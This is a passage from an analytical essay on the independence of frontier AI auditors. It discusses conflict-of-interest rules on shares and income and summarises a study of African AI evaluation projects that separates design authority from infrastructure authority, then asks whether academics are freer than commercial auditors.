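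The rule on shares would exclude many experts. Tech Policy Press notes that auditors are likely to recruit from AI companies, whose former staff usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. But the rule, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, covers only shares in the company being evaluated. A former Anthropic engineer who still held Anthropic shares could audit OpenAI, a competitor, and might gain if the report damaged it. A stricter rule would cover shares in any frontier developer.

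Clubic reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Dependence is harder to check than share ownership. Accenture is too large to depend on one AI developer, but its Faculty business might come to depend on Anthropic, given the size of the joint investment.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, but it only alerts readers to a conflict of interest without removing it.

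Limiting the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client would address dependence more directly, but the market has few clients. Six companies signed the White House Accord. An auditor that earned the same amount from each of them and had no other income would get 16.7% from each, which would break a 15% limit. It would need other customers, such as hospitals or banks that use AI, or money from a fund or donors. A strict limit would therefore favour large consulting firms with many other clients. These firms may know less about frontier models and may want to sell the developers other services.

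### Does taking part give academics any authority?

An academic on an audit team may have no financial conflict of interest and still have little say in the audit. Adan and colleagues (November 2026) found that African evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. They based this finding on a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

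One framework divides power over an evaluation into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to score it and how to analyse the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. "Access" covers the terms on which others provide these resources, including how long they last and who can withdraw them. "Adequacy" concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system. "Independence" is the ability to choose a target, run and repeat the tests, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

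The team searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 candidates and kept 12. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | A joint test in several languages, a study of medical chatbots, a study of fetal ultrasound | None in the joint test, not assessed in the others |
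| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test language models | Partial |
| Africans | Partly Africans | Lelapa AI's tests of its own language model | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | Sunbird AI on speech recognition, SAfriSenti on judging the sentiment of text | High |
| Africans | Nobody, because the team ran no models | A critique of a medical test, a review of AI in higher education | Over the critique or review only |

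The partially independent projects depended on resources that others could withdraw. IrokoBench, for example, relied on five short-term sources of computing, each with its own application. Money was not always the obstacle, since the ultrasound study needed only one consumer-grade GPU. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for that study, and ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions are listed as authors for collecting images, but none of those institutions designed the study or did the analysis.

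To find out whether the pattern was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded what each member did in three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led a test also ran the models. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running any model. Canada is rich, so poverty alone cannot explain the division of labour. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the AI agent test without leading it, and only Kenya's did not run models.

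This division may have affected quality. In the test of agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers could judge the Kiswahili answers, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes that led the test. The study cannot show that Kenyan control would have prevented the scoring errors.

Its main finding is also partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without infrastructure could hardly score well. They also treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource but credits from a technology company as only partly the evaluator's, which helps to explain why Sunbird, with a grant, scored higher than Lelapa, with free Microsoft credits. Published records cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run the models.

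Sunbird and SAfriSenti, the two projects with high independence, are poor examples for auditing a closed model because they ran models on computers they owned or paid for and needed no developer's permission. None of the 12 projects documented access to a proprietary system's internals or to an unreleased model. By the same standard, METR would probably reach only partial independence in its work at Anthropic, despite its $71 million, because Anthropic can end the arrangement.

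The study is more useful as a list of terms to negotiate. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a test, including its scoring, and get direct access to the model. They also recommend written terms that last several years and give participants the right to publish separately and keep using the materials. A pharmacologist who joins an audit could reasonably demand control over how the drug questions are scored and the right to reuse them on public models. Direct access to an unreleased model would be harder to get, so the auditor could instead promise to rerun any test the pharmacologist asked for, within a fixed budget.

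### Are academics freer than commercial auditors?

One clear advantage professors have over commercial auditors is that their university pays their salaries whatever a developer thinks of their work. An auditing firm that loses a large client may have to lay off staff, while a tenured professor who loses access to a model still has a job and can study something else.

The advantage is smaller for anyone whose research depends on the company. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure face pressure even if nobody censors them, because they might lose future access after an unwelcome finding. Uhura shows this dependence, even though an African research community designed the test and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits, and several of the authors were affiliated with a model provider. Nothing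 suggests that this distorted the results, but the team would have had to find another way to pay if OpenAI had declined to renew the credits.

Company grants can carry conditions as strict as those in an auditor's contract. OpenAI, for example, reviews publications by the economists it funds. Refusing the money does not remove all of the company's influence, as the 2020 Meta study showed.

As a small nonprofit, METR can make one rule for everyone who works there, so its ban on company money is stricter than most universities could manage.

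So the claim that academics are freer holds mainly for established academics who test public products with public money. They are probably freer than any auditor under contract, but they also have the least access. A public funder could extend that freedom to more people fairly cheaply. Replacing the usual $1,000 in company credits for 1,000 academics would cost $1 million, about the price of one audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level. Those academics could then buy access to released models on the same terms as any other customer, and would have no company credits to lose by publishing an unwelcome result.
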